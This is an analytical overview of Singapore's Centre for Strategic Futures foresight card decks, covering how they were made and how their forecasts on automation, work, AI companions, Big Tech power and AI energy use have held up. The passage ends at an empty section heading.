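# AI and technology in the Driving Forces publications of Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures

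## What the Driving Forces publications are and how they are made

The Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF), a foresight think tank in Singapore's Prime Minister's Office, publishes the Driving Forces cards to start discussions among civil servants and others about the country's long-term future. Each card covers one driving force, a trend that CSF expects to shape Singapore over about twenty years. CSF has published two decks, one looking to 2035 and one to 2040, which succeeded an older set of cards called the Future Deck. CSF calls its work strategic foresight, which means systematically studying several possible futures to inform decisions and planning, rather than predicting one future.

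Foresight in the Singapore government began in the late 1980s, when the Ministry of Defence started to experiment with scenario planning, in which planners write several stories of plausible futures and test their plans against each. The ministry was investing heavily in acquisitions and needed to look ten to fifteen years ahead, as the Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) explains in *Conversations for the Future*, its 2017 account of its own methods. According to CSF's *Who We Are* page, the government set up a Scenario Planning Office under the Prime Minister in 1995 to write scenarios for the whole of government, and renamed it the Strategic Policy Office in 2003. It founded CSF inside that office in 2009 to look into possible blind spots, pursue open-ended research and try out new methods. On 1 July 2015 CSF moved into the new Strategy Group, which coordinates planning across ministries.

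CSF's position is deliberately awkward, because it needs some distance from the policy units whose assumptions it challenges. It describes itself as "tolerated but not embraced", an old description of the scenario team at the oil company Shell. The 2015 move brought CSF closer to those units. CSF thinks this helped, because it can now better see what worries policymakers and has a better chance of turning research into something they can use.

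### From interviews to cards

The web page for the current deck, the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Driving Forces Cards* (2022), briefly describes the method. CSF interviews key stakeholders in several rounds, so that the scenarios as a whole address each group's main concerns. It then clusters what it has heard into broadly defined driving forces. These contain predetermined elements, which are likely to stay stable and predictable, and critical uncertainties, which could plausibly develop in several directions.

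The 2035 deck is the better documented case. It grew out of the National Scenarios, a government-wide exercise that CSF repeats every three to five years. The team began by interviewing senior decision makers about trends, challenges and opportunities, to settle which question the scenarios should address and to learn what these people took for granted. CSF asked some of them to criticise a preliminary collection of driving forces, so that it could see where its research clashed with their beliefs. More than 80 officers from different agencies then took part in the research, first gathering material widely and then deciding what mattered most. A smaller team inside CSF synthesised the results. In earlier exercises, CSF had gone to the agencies only after the scenarios were complete. This time, CSF recounts, it turned the research into cards and had people discuss them while the scenarios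 were still in progress.

The distinction between predetermined elements and critical uncertainties matters most at the scenario stage. Predetermined elements change slowly and belong in every scenario, while critical uncertainties make the scenarios differ. For example, if a population is sure to age but immigration policy might tighten or loosen, every scenario will include many old people, but who looks after them will vary.

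On the cards page, CSF writes that driving forces contain both known and open elements, but a line later it treats whole forces as either known or open. The first description fits the 2035 deck better, since all 18 cards have something known and something open.

Interviewing stakeholders favours the concerns they already have, so a trend that worries none of them is less likely to be included in the deck. CSF acknowledges in *Conversations for the Future* that scenario planning is also poor at catching sudden shocks, because extending present trends forward leaves out sharp breaks. Outsiders have little information with which to check the process. CSF's descriptions of the driving forces work name no interviewees and give no rule for deciding when several remarks amount to one force. For the 2040 deck, CSF mentions consulting local and international experts but does not say how many.

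### The Future Deck

The Future Deck came from a separate exercise that CSF designed for those shocks. Since 2009, CSF has searched for issues it calls Emerging Strategic Issues, which are not yet critical but could have a large impact and take the government by surprise. It ran the first search with the consultancy Global Business Network and found 50 issues in six months. For the second, CSF spent 2012 interviewing experts, holding workshops with academics and collecting ideas from officers in various agencies. This produced a database of over 300 ideas. The team assessed each idea for the strength of the evidence, the likely impact on public policy and the government's readiness, then wrote up the top issues as cards, according to *Sight* (Centre for Strategic Futures, 2014).

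CSF probably finished the Future Deck at the end of 2012, made small changes early the next year and released it in the middle of 2013. In *Sight*, Kwa Chin Lum, then head of CSF, referred to the "Emerging Strategic Issues cards" as complete at the end of 2012. These are the same cards as the deck, since the sample card reproduced in *Sight*, on the automation of high-end jobs, also appears in the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Future Deck*. The public version must differ at least slightly from the December 2012 set, because it cites a news article of 7 February 2013. The Strategy Group's copy of the Centre for Strategic Futures' *ESI Project 2.0* (2013) page dates the deck 3 June 2013, while CSF's own copy of the page gives 1 August 2013.

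CSF's count of the issues also varies. It is 48 on both web pages and in a diagram in *Sight*, 50 in the text beside that diagram, and 49 in *Conversations for the Future*. The figure of 48 has the most support. The cards fall into nine topic groups, including Singapore society, the future of work, sustainability and conflict.

A Future Deck card pairs a provocative question with a few sentences and a statistic or quotation. One has the question "The next powerful political force?" and, overleaf, the suggestion that the elderly of the future might be better organised and demand greater benefits. CSF picked such issues partly because the government was not ready for them, whereas a driving force is a trend that is already visible. A driving force that later reversed would therefore be a mistake, while a Future Deck issue may have been worth a card even if it never materialised.

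### The 2035 and 2040 decks

The Strategy Group's *Driving Forces Cards 2035* (2016) page bears the date 15 December 2016. The deck has 18 cards in four groups.

| Group | Cards |
|---|---|
| Technology | Human augmentation; human substitution; information flows; the future of the internet |
| Economy | Changing aspirations; circulating talent; digital barons and talent superhubs; innovating platforms; people as businesses |
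| Global environment | Changing global order; climate change and the carbon regime; the water, energy, food and land nexus; international rules |
| Singaporean society | Ageing; the changing texture of society; national identity; urban governance; the lived experience |

Four of the 18 cards are about technology, but it also comes up on others. Artificial intelligence appears on an economy card, automation on the card about the global order, and driverless cars on the card about living space.

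Work on the 2040 deck began during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020 CSF had identified five medium-term shifts that it attributed to the virus, and it then looked further ahead. Seema Gail Parkash, who was deputy head of CSF, explains in *A World Reaching Inflection Point* (2022) that over twenty years, demographic change and disruptive technologies were arguably at least as important as the pandemic. In 2021 CSF developed a deck of 17 driving forces and five wildcards, meaning surprising events that would have game-changing effects. The wildcards serve a little of the Future Deck's purpose again, because they cover sudden changes that a list of trends would miss.

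CSF admits that the lines between the 17 forces are often arbitrary, and it laid five themes across them:

- The "Digireal", CSF's word for the zone where physical and digital life mix, is taking shape.
- Physical constraints, such as carbon limits and scarce natural resources, are inescapable.
- Power and influence are shifting within and between states, and towards private actors.
- The ways in which countries and people depend on one another are changing.
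- Societies are renegotiating their values and beliefs, with inequality as a major cause.

It also sorted the forces into three clusters, which CSF explains in the downloadable version of the same article. Contextual realities cover the outside world, such as the rise and decline of major powers, the climate and the energy transition. Lived realities cover daily life, including where people get their information and the choices technology gives them about reproduction, mental capacity and longevity. Institutional realities lie between the two and include the domestic public and private sectors and the international trading and financial systems. CSF adds that there is no right or wrong way to categorise the forces and invites teams to try their own groupings. Technology, which had its own group in the 2035 deck, no longer has a separate cluster.

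### How a card works

Every card in the Centre for Strategic Futures' (CSF) *Driving Forces Cards 2035* has three panels: "Where we are", "What we know" and "What we don't know". CSF has explained elsewhere that these panels correspond to the current state of play, some predetermined elements and some critical uncertainties. The card on ageing is worth reading closely because ageing is among the most predictable social trends.

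Under "Where we are", CSF wrote that one in four Singaporeans will be 65 or older by 2035, up from one in eight in 2015. It added that an ageing and shrinking workforce could hinder growth, and that families are the main source of support for the elderly. Under "What we know", it wrote that public spending on healthcare and infrastructure will rise to meet the needs of an older population, that people will live longer and better, and that the future elderly, being richer and better educated, will have more purchasing power and "may be more politically assertive". In the last panel, CSF asked whether society can close the gap in care and adapt the city to diverse needs, whether the economy can adjust to fewer workers and new patterns of consumption, how smaller families will affect care within the family, and whether a new social compact can accommodate what the elderly want.

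Some of the card's statements do not fit neatly under their headings. The most predetermined statement on the card is the one-in-four figure, which CSF put under "Where we are" although it describes 2035. Everyone who will be 65 by then was already in middle age when the deck appeared, but the share also depends on the number of younger people, so births and immigration could still change it. Under "What we know", the rise in public spending is stated firmly, but it depends on decisions the government has yet to make. The same heading includes a remark about political assertiveness that closely resembles a what-if about elderly voters in the Future Deck three years earlier, and only the word "may" marks it as speculation. The four questions are open and make no predictions, so events by 2035 cannot prove them wrong.

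### What the disclaimers leave to judge

CSF cautions in both decks that the cards are not predictions, that they are not exhaustive, and that the views on them do not necessarily reflect those of the Singapore government or even of CSF itself. The Future Deck has the caution about views but not the one about predictions. A later copy of the 2035 deck, also titled *Driving Forces Cards 2035*, adds an introduction in which CSF offers "possibilities not predictions".

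*Thinking About Tomorrow*, the recent handbook from the Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF), explains why CSF declines to make predictions. CSF argues that prediction works where cause and effect follow a reliable pattern, as with electricity demand or the next quarter's procurement, and that foresight is for cases where the pattern breaks. It draws on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risk, where the probabilities are known or measurable, from uncertainty, where nobody can specify them. The 2035 cards therefore give no probabilities, so they can't be scored the way a forecaster's predictions can.

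The cards are still open to criticism. CSF introduced the 2040 set as forces "that we believe will shape the operating context in 2040", and a belief about what will happen can prove wrong whatever it is called. Three tests are fair. First, a factual claim can be false, such as the claim that one in eight Singaporeans were 65 or older in 2015. Second, a stated direction can prove wrong, as it would if public spending on the elderly fell. Third, an important question can be missing. CSF cautions that the cards are not exhaustive, which weakens the third test, but the test still applies because the government founded CSF partly to find blind spots. By December 2026 the 2035 deck is ten years old and a little past the middle of its run, while the 2040 deck has had about five years of nineteen, so a direction that has not yet appeared may still do so.

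### Whether a newer deck exists

According to Parkash, CSF produces a set of driving forces every three to five years. The last two date from 2016 and 2021, so the next would be due by about the end of 2026, but no successor is known. In both January and July 2026, CSF's *Driving Forces Cards* page listed the 2040 deck as current and the 2035 deck in the archive. CSF's home page listed no newer set in August, and a web search for "Driving Forces 2045" finds nothing. Whether CSF released a deck between September and December 2026 is unconfirmed.

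## What the decks said about automation and the future of work

CSF wrote about automation in all three decks, and its thinking changed between 2013 and 2021. In the Future Deck it mostly asked which jobs machines could do, but by the 2040 deck it was asking who would gain from automation.

### The robot card and its figure for 2030

In the Future Deck, the Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) asked "Can a robot do your job?" on a card about high-end work. CSF wrote that machines had begun to understand speech and recognise complex patterns, which people had thought only humans could do. Earlier automation had hit manufacturing, and the next wave would reach accounting, finance, sales, marketing and legal services. People in high-end jobs would then need the abilities that machines lacked, which CSF listed as asking the right questions, solving unexpected problems and programming machines.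 It quoted Andrew McAfee of MIT, who cited an estimate that one lawyer was now as productive as 500 used to be. McAfee thought firms might hire only a few people next time and buy software to read the documents, but he did not expect them to dismiss the other 499.

The card also charts the share of existing jobs that computers are likely to displace by 2030. The figure is probably 60%, the total in the source that CSF cites, a 2008 workshop summary from the US National Research Council. Its chapter *Promising New Data and Research Methods* describes how the economist Stuart Elliott arrived at that total. He took 52 abilities from O*NET, a US database that rates, on a seven-point scale, the abilities each occupation requires. He set aside 30 at which he believed computers already beat people and grouped the rest into language, reasoning, vision and movement. In language, reading a street sign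 scores 2, writing a letter of recommendation 4 and lecturing on a technical subject 6.

Elliott then read recent articles in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He assumed that researchers would take ten years to develop the ideas and employers another ten to adopt the results. On those assumptions, computers in 2030 would reach level 4 in language, level 5 in reasoning, and level 3 in vision and movement. He counted an occupation's jobs as open to displacement if the occupation required no more than those levels.

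| US occupational group | Share of jobs open to displacement by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Sales | 93% |
| Office and administrative support | 90% |
| Building and grounds cleaning | 78% |
| Business and financial operations | 32% |
| Legal | 6% |
| All occupations | 60% |

These numbers fit the card badly. CSF named legal services among the next to be hit, but legal work has the lowest figure of all 22 groups in Elliott's table. The figure for business and finance is about half the average. Sales does fit, although that group includes shop assistants as well as the higher-end staff CSF had in mind. Elliott was also estimating what computers would be able to do, but CSF labelled his estimates as what was likely to happen. He had warned his audience that "you are not supposed to believe any of this", because it was only a pilot.

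Kenneth Spenner, a sociologist who responded to Elliott at the workshop, found the approach promising but objected that technology can only destroy jobs in the model. He said that the model, if applied thirty years earlier, would have correctly predicted the end of the telephone operator but not the call centres and telemarketing firms that digital switching made possible.

The 60% figure also describes the United States. *Automation, Computerisation and Future Employment in Singapore* (Lee, 2016) found that about a quarter of Singapore's employment was at high risk of computerisation, using a method that Frey and Osborne of Oxford published in 2013. That method differs too much from the one behind the 60% figure for either result to refute the other, but anyone at a Singapore workshop who read the chart as a local forecast would have been misled.

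CSF's text has proved more accurate than its chart. Language models now draft contracts, reports and marketing copy, so AI has reached the office work that CSF named. But CSF did not foresee generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images or code. It described machines that recognise things, and McAfee's software reads documents without writing any. CSF also expected programming to remain a human strength, but it is one of the things language models do best. Elliott was too cautious about language as well, since these models can already write a technical lecture.

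### Careers, freelancers and driverless cars

On a companion card, CSF wrote that technology was already wiping out routine middle-skill jobs, and that the growth of higher education in India and China had brought stiff competition for those that remained. People with rare skills could sell them worldwide and keep the productivity gains from automation. Low-end jobs such as cleaning were growing because employers could neither outsource them nor automate them cheaply, but fewer jobs suited most people with diplomas and degrees. Elliott had counted 78% of cleaning jobs as open to displacement. Both can be right, since he considered only whether a computer would be able to do the work, not what it would cost.

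CSF also suggested that if whole categories of jobs became obsolete, more people would have to retrain and change jobs in mid-career, and pay might stop rising steadily with experience. It compared the new wage path to a roller coaster and noted that it would poorly suit people who wanted to buy a home or raise children. Another card was about skilled freelancers. Of the two million people registered with Elance, an online marketplace for freelance work, 42% had a bachelor's degree and 24% a master's. CSF suggested that workers might one day juggle several "gigs". Registrations are weak evidence for that, because they don't show how much work people found on the site.

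On its driverless-car card, CSF cited a prediction by TechCast, a forecasting service, that 30% of cars would be "intelligent cars" by 2019. It then described the effects of driverless cars: roads would carry more traffic, "robo-taxis" might replace both public transport and private cars, and parking lots would disappear. The forecast was wrong if TechCast meant driverless cars, since none were on general sale in 2019, but 30% may not have been far off if it meant cars that can brake or stay in lane by themselves. Robotaxis now carry paying passengers in some American and Chinese cities, so as a forecast of driverless cars it was right about the direction but far too early. CSF mentioned driverless cars again in the 2035 deck, without a date.

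### The human substitution card

Three years after the Future Deck, the 2035 deck had a card on automation, called "human substitution". The Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) defined it as technology that takes over human jobs and roles by being "physically, mentally or socially superior". This definition is too narrow, because a machine that does a job slightly worse but much more cheaply can also replace a person. CSF's examples were self-driving vehicles, algorithms that do lawyers' work, and AIs that serve as friends or romantic partners. All three appear under "Where we are", as if the technology were ready in 2016.

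Under "What we know", CSF wrote that heavy investment would keep improving these technologies and lowering their cost. It offered IBM Watson, which had become famous for winning a television quiz, as proof. CSF wrote that Watson could already diagnose at least as accurately as human doctors and was likely to improve further. The card cites no study for the claim about diagnosis.

Watson's later record in medicine was poor. Its best-known medical product, Watson for Oncology, recommended treatments for patients whose cancer doctors had already diagnosed, so it did not test the claim on the card. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas shelved its own Watson project after spending about US$62 million, and in 2022 IBM sold the data and software of its Watson Health business to an investment firm. These outcomes don't measure Watson's accuracy, but a product that matched doctors and kept improving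 should have done better. CSF still left the sentence unchanged in its later copy of the deck. The card's general expectation that investment would make such systems more capable has held up, but CSF was wrong to present a claim about one company's product as settled knowledge.

In the last panel, CSF asked whether automation would push people "higher up the value chain" or replace them entirely. A lawyer whose document review is automated, for example, might move on to harder, better-paid cases or have no work at all. CSF left out a third possibility, that the lawyer takes a worse job, even though it had suggested this in its card on middle-skill jobs. It also asked whether governments, unions and society would push back, and which countries would have the talent to stay competitive.

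### Why automation is both a cure and a threat

CSF wrote in the headline of its human substitution card that technology can help Singapore overcome its shortages of land and labour, "but also destroy jobs". The labour shortage comes up on several other cards. On the one about circulating talent, CSF wrote that low birth rates and ageing would shrink the local workforce, so Singapore would need foreign workers unless companies relied more on technology. Those workers' home countries were growing richer and would offer them better opportunities. On the card about the global order, CSF listed automation among the developments that could help ageing economies with too few workers.

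A country can be short of workers even as automation puts people out of work, because those people may not suit the vacant jobs. Suppose Singapore lacks bus drivers and nurses. Driverless buses would relieve part of the shortage, but software that reads contracts would displace some lawyers, few of whom could or would become nurses. On the card about changing aspirations, CSF described a similar mismatch without mentioning machines: young graduates may end up under-employed if their numbers grow faster than the supply of jobs they expect. Whether automation relieves the shortage or adds to unemployment therefore depends on which jobs it affects first and how easily people can retrain, neither of which CSF estimated.

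### Augmented workers and people as businesses

Technology might also improve workers instead of replacing them. In the Future Deck, CSF had suggested that employers might one day require staff to take drugs that sharpen the mind, and noted that the US Air Force already offered pilots one before long missions. The 2035 card on human augmentation is broader and includes bionic limbs, robotic suits and genetic screening. CSF expected these technologies to become much more effective and much cheaper. Its evidence was the price of sequencing a person's genome, which fell from US$95 million in 2001 to little more than US$1,000 by 2015. Cheaper sequencing makes it easier to read genes, but it does not make a bionic arm cheaper or a drug more effective.

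CSF then asked which human skills would remain relevant at work, and suggested empathy, integrity and the ability to connect. The Future Deck had listed programming among its answers to the same question. The newer suggestions are not obviously safer from automation, since CSF had imagined on the neighbouring card that machines could be good enough companions to stand in for friends.

Gig work, in which people sell their labour by the task or by the hour, had moved to a card called "People as businesses". CSF wrote there that contract workers are sometimes cheaper than salaried ones and that some people may prefer a portfolio of tasks to a secure job. It left open how far such arrangements would spread and whether people would be short of work more often. A Ministry of Manpower survey provides a baseline but does not show a trend. *Say Hello to the New Work Order* (Chew and Tang, 2019) reported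 that freelancing was the main job of 167,000 people in Singapore in 2016, and that about 200,000 did some freelance work.

### Two essays between the decks

An essay by Angel Chew and Liana Tang, who worked at CSF, develops three of the 2035 cards: human substitution, people as businesses, and innovating platforms, which is about firms such as Uber. They combined two uncertainties, whether people would have more or less work, and whether that work would come as jobs or as separate tasks. Of the four combinations, they merged the two with more work because these looked so alike.

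In "Gigworld", there is less work and most of it comes as tasks. People piece together an income from temporary gigs, and those who can offer human contact do best. In "Slowdown", there is also less work, but people still have jobs. Office workers go home at four, nobody dares to resign, and experiments with a universal basic income fail in the West because tax revenue cannot sustain them. "Second-Class Skills" has plenty of work, but only at the very top and the very bottom. Retraining fails to close the gap, and some of those left behind apply AI's insights until AI replaces them too.

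Chew and Tang focused more on how such changes would affect people's lives than on how many jobs would disappear. They argued that gig workers may lack steady colleagues and so lose friendships, a sense of identity and contact with people from other backgrounds. They supported this with surveys, press reports and a CSF roundtable. Some of their inferences are large, such as the one from weaker ties at work to possible radicalisation.

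Tang was more hopeful in "Digital Shakeup", an essay in the same tenth-anniversary issue of the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Foresight*. She argued that the most value would come from people working with machines, or "co-bots", rather than from replacing people. One example was an AI doctor from the British company Babylon Health, which scored 82% on a diagnostic exam for trainee doctors, against an average of 72%. She thought doctors would keep their jobs but do more treating and less diagnosing. Passing an exam is easier than diagnosing patients in a clinic, so this evidence is not much stronger than the claim about Watson.

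Her other example was a 2005 online chess tournament in which amateurs working with computers beat a computer playing alone. Tang concluded that humans and machines need each other to perform at their best. One tournament isn't enough to support such a general claim, and chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Some jobs may pass through a stage of cooperation on the way to full automation, which is roughly what happens to the workers in "Second-Class Skills".

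### Who gains, in the 2040 deck

In an essay on the themes of the 2040 deck, Parkash discusses work under the renegotiation of values and beliefs. The full version from the Centre for Strategic Futures treats labour disruption as an important cause of inequality. Parkash argues that new technology used to raise productivity and living standards equitably, but that this link appears to have broken as labour lost bargaining power to capital. In many industrialised countries, highly skilled workers and the owners of technology and capital have prospered, while blue-collar employment has shrunk. Gig workers fall through safety nets that governments built for people with stable jobs.

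Parkash then said that some people want to respond with stronger collective bargaining and with taxes on wealth, data or robots. The taxes would pay for retraining, and for a guaranteed public-sector job or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). She called the taxes controversial and did not endorse any of the proposals.

The passage cites no evidence for the broken link, and its account of the past is too favorable, since many factory workers in early industrial Britain waited decades for higher wages. In the robot card, CSF had asked what machines could do. Parkash put more emphasis on how people would share the proceeds, which CSF had already considered in 2013 when it wrote that people with rare skills would capture the gains from automation.

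In Parkash's essay, the losers are mostly blue-collar and gig workers, and highly skilled workers are among the winners. The passage does not mention accountants and lawyers, whom CSF had singled out eight years earlier. The essay appeared in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT showed that AI could do a good deal of professional work. On this point, the older deck was closer to what happened.

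### Evidence from Singapore

Singapore's safety nets did have this gap. The Civil Service College's *Trends and Shifts in Employment* explains that many policies assumed a worker has an employer, so many freelancers fell outside some of the protection. The government has since narrowed the gap by improving freelancers' access to medical benefits and insurance in 2018 and through the Platform Workers Act. Since January 2025, delivery riders and private-hire drivers have received retirement contributions and compensation for injuries at work under the Act.

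The government has become less confident about professional jobs. HRM Asia's *Singapore unveils refreshed economic strategy with workforce transformation at its core* (2026) covers the launch of the Economic Strategy Review, which sets the country's economic direction for the next five to ten years. At the launch, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said that Singapore can no longer assume that growth will produce as many good jobs as before. He said the government could not protect every job but aimed to protect every worker, by providing career advice and training before disruption happens. Jenny Lee, an investor who served on one of the review's committees, said that jobs would be redesigned rather than lost. But she also described AI companies that earn large profits with very small teams, which is close to Parkash's worry about capital and labour.

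The unions have not pushed back, judging by their leader's statements. People Matters reported that Ng Chee Meng, who heads the National Trades Union Congress, urged Singaporeans to "embrace the disruption" and asked for a fair transition for workers. This only partly answers the question on the human substitution card, because the congress has long worked closely with the ruling party and individual workers may feel differently.

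In July 2025, the Singapore University of Technology and Design's *Future of Innovation* series predicted that automation would take over much of the routine work of accounts assistants. In digital marketing, it predicted that automation would take over analytical and technical work before strategy and creative work. CSF had named both accounting and marketing in 2013. SUSS IAL's *Navigating AI-Driven Skill Change* compares seven job roles in Singapore and the United States and concludes that fixed job roles are losing relevance, which agrees with the roller-coaster card.

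These speeches and forecasts support the direction CSF described, but none of them shows how many accountants or lawyers in Singapore have lost work to AI, or whether those who did moved to better jobs, moved to worse ones or stopped working. Ministry of Manpower figures on employment, vacancies and pay in each occupation would be a better test, particularly if they separated firms that use AI heavily from those that don't.

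## What the decks said about AI in digital life, information and power

CSF wrote little about AI in the 2035 deck outside the card on human substitution. The deck's other digital cards are about information, the internet and large technology companies, and in them CSF mainly asked whether governments or private companies would be in charge. Five years later, Parkash returned to that question and gave AI a larger role, both as something people talk to and as a heavy user of energy.

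### Information and the internet in the 2035 deck

On the card about information flows, the Centre for Strategic Futures wrote that information was more valuable than ever and harder for governments to control. Companies with access to a lot of data had gained influence, and online communities built around shared interests had begun to challenge governments. CSF asked who would control information, and whether states could use digital technology well enough to stay relevant alongside the digital giants.

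The evidence on the card is weak. CSF cited a projection that the "Big Data" market would be worth US$122 billion by 2025, without giving a source or defining the market. The figure looks low if it includes AI hardware, since Nvidia alone sold about US$115 billion of data-centre products in the year to January 2025. CSF also wrote that countries were forming alliances based on their approach to the digital world, and gave as an example the Digital 5, a group of governments that mainly exchanged advice on running public services online. A better example came later, when Singapore signed an agreement on digital trade rules with Chile and New Zealand in 2020.

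CSF wrote on its internet card that the network relied on openness and common standards, and that isolated networks such as the "Dark Web" were not in mainstream use. It warned that connecting ever more devices could lead to a "catastrophic cyberspace breakdown". It left open whether the internet would split into incompatible blocs, whether code-breaking would outpace encryption, and whether governments could keep up with the digital abilities of other organisations.

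Blocs had partly formed by 2016. China's filters already kept hundreds of millions of people off Google and Facebook, so separate services were in mainstream use there. The blocs are still technically compatible, though, because Chinese and American networks exchange data by the same protocols. A breakdown of roughly the kind CSF feared came in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. It spread because so many organisations relied on one supplier, whereas CSF had worried about the number of connected devices.

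The Centre for Strategic Futures was wise to treat encryption as an open question. Its Future Deck had wrongly stated that people were already applying quantum computers to code-breaking, and that such machines could in theory provide unlimited computing power. The quantum computers of 2013 could not break any code in real use, and even an ideal one speeds up only certain kinds of calculation. The threat to encryption is still serious enough that the US standards agency, NIST, published encryption standards in 2024 designed to withstand quantum computers.

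### Digital barons and superhubs

The Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) explained on its card "Digital barons and talent superhubs" why a few digital companies might come to dominate. A company such as Google or Alibaba runs on algorithms and a platform, so it can add customers without building shops or factories. On a marketplace, more sellers attract more buyers, who attract more sellers, so the biggest platform tends to pull further ahead. Such a company also needs few offices to serve the whole world. CSF suggested that these companies could become "the next railroad barons". They would put their offices where skilled people live, more skilled people would move there, and a few cities would become super-hubs.

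A large network does not always win, however. Uber, which CSF praised on another card for combining several kinds of innovation, sold its South-East Asian business in 2018 to Grab, a regional rival based in Singapore. Riders benefit from having many drivers nearby, so Uber's drivers in Chicago did not make its service more useful in Singapore. The argument is strongest for services such as social media sites, where users everywhere benefit from the same network.

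AI appears on this card only as a skill. CSF asked whether more Singaporeans would learn to use technologies such as AI, and whether Singapore would have enough local talent to attract digital companies. The companies that build AI have since clustered around San Francisco, much as the superhub argument implies. But they have not grown "without many physical assets". Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than US$300 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on data centres and chips.

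### The Digireal and AI companions

Parkash's essay is the best evidence for the 2040 deck. It covers the five themes rather than individual cards, so it is unclear which cards are about technology and whether any card or wildcard is devoted to AI. The Centre for Strategic Futures does not mention AI in its short descriptions of the deck's three clusters.

AI has a part in the Digireal, the zone where physical and digital life mix. Parkash traced this zone to three sources: electronic payments, which moved shopping online; virtual and augmented reality; and AI that animates bots and avatars. People may use the bots for tasks, but they may also form relationships with them. Her example was children who have "existential exchanges" with voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. She also saw benefits in virtual worlds, as with Fran Swenson, a woman in her eighties with Parkinson's disease who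 used Second Life to raise money for research and attend a weekly support group.

CSF had already mentioned AI friends and romantic partners in the 2035 deck, and both texts have held up well on this point. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, nearly three-quarters of teenagers in the United States said they had tried an AI companion, and about half used one regularly. Parkash was less accurate about the form, since most people talk to companions by typing or speaking into a phone, while virtual reality remains a niche in which Meta has lost tens of billions of dollars. Siri and Alexa could barely hold a conversation in 2021, and companions only became good enough to attract so many people with generative AI.

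Parkash expected the Digireal to divide societies. Some people would be "analogue-by-choice" and others would lack the means or skills to take part, so people would have fewer experiences in common. She grouped them together, although people who refuse to go online need a staffed counter and those who can't afford a phone may only need a phone. Parkash also warned that digital life might affect attention, memory and teenagers' mental health. The paragraph containing these warnings cites only a 2017 *WIRED* article about Second Life, which is far too little evidence for such broad claims.

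On AI personhood, Parkash wrote only that some people might struggle with the notion of "AI personhood and personality", for religious or other reasons. She did not distinguish between the two, although someone could accept that a chatbot has a personality and still deny that it has rights. Legal personhood is a separate matter that does not depend on having feelings, since the law already treats companies as persons.

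"Sue", a short story by Chan Jun Hong in *Foresight*, the 2019 anniversary issue from the Centre for Strategic Futures, illustrates the problem. A man forces a kiss on the woman who tidies his flat. His wife comes home and beats the woman's head in with a saucepan while she screams. When a worried neighbour looks in, the wife explains that Sue is just the robot helper. The reader, who has assumed until then that Sue is human, must decide whether the couple have wronged anyone.

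### Big Tech and information operations

Parkash argues that private actors are gaining powers that used to belong to states, such as using force legitimately and providing public goods. Her main example is Big Tech. The large platforms moved first and benefited from network effects, as CSF had described in 2016. They then used their data to improve their products and their money to buy or suppress competitors. Parkash adds that technology companies develop cyberweapons, issue cryptocurrencies and verify people's identities.

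Parkash writes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle control 67% of the world's cloud infrastructure, the rented computers on which many governments and businesses run. The fourth company should probably be Alibaba, not Oracle. Synergy Research Group, which tracks the market, estimated that at the end of 2020 Amazon had 32%, Microsoft 20%, Google 9% and the Chinese company Alibaba 6%, which adds up to 67%. Oracle had only about 2%. These shares measure customer spending, which is not quite the same as control. Amazon, Microsoft and Google still had a little over 60% of a much larger market in 2025. Many AI companies rent computing power from them, so Parkash's concern about concentration now applies to AI as well, although she did not make that connection.

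It is less clear that these companies have taken over powers of the state. American regulators opposed Facebook's planned cryptocurrency, by then called Diem, and its backers announced the sale of its assets three days after Parkash's essay appeared. Parkash herself noted that China had cracked down on companies such as Ant, Tencent and Didi, and that the European Union, India, South Korea and others were enforcing competition law more strictly. She thought the outcome of these efforts was uncertain because the companies were lobbying harder and many governments wanted a large share of the digital economy for themselves.

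Parkash also discussed information operations, which are organised campaigns to manipulate what people believe. Troll farms use fake accounts to appeal to a group's fears or hopes, often on several sides of the same dispute, and make the sides angrier. Algorithms that promote whatever gets attention can then spread fringe views further. According to Parkash, Eastern European troll farms ran the most popular Facebook pages for Christian and for Black American content before the 2020 US election. She presented this as the work of geopolitical adversaries, but popular pages also earn advertising money, so their popularity alone is not proof of a political motive.

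### How much energy AI uses

In 2016 CSF had stressed how few physical assets digital companies need. Parkash stressed the opposite in her theme on physical constraints, writing that digital technology relies on vast resources, above all energy. She wrote that the computing power used to train large AI models had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018 and was doubling every 3.4 months. Both figures come from OpenAI's analysis of the largest training runs. That rate is more than elevenfold a year, which could not last. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that computing power for training leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year.

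Parkash also says that training "common large AI models" emits nearly five times as much carbon as an average American car does in its lifetime, including its manufacture. She took the figure from an *MIT Technology Review* article about a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. But in the paper, that figure, about 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, is for neural architecture search, a rare procedure in which a computer tries out thousands of designs for a model. Strubell's team estimated that training BERT, a widely used language model of the time, emitted about 1,400 pounds, or roughly 1% of a car's lifetime emissions.

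Even for that procedure, the estimate was 88 times too high. Google had carried out the search, and David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, later calculated that it had emitted about 3.2 tonnes, or some 6% of one car's lifetime emissions. Strubell's team had assumed that every trial used the full-size model, but Google had used a much smaller one, which made the estimate about 19 times too high. Google's chips and data centres also emitted only about a fifth as much for the same work as the American averages Strubell's team had used. Patterson's paper came out in April 2021, several months before Parkash consulted the article.

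Energy has still become a serious constraint on AI because of the amount of computing involved. In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres had used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of global use, and would use about 945 by 2030. These figures include data centres that do other work, but the agency named AI as the most important cause of the growth. A single request uses little electricity. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. But people send AI models billions of prompts a day, and companies keep training new models. Parkash was therefore right about the trend, although her figure for cars was wrong.

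Singapore met this limit early. Data centres used about 7% of its electricity in 2020. The government stopped approving new ones in 2019 and began to lift the pause only in 2022. Parkash did not mention the pause, although it was the clearest local example of her theme. She did note that a different way of validating cryptocurrency transactions might cut energy use by 99.99%. Ethereum adopted it in September 2022 and cut its electricity use by more than 99%.

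### What is thin or missing on AI

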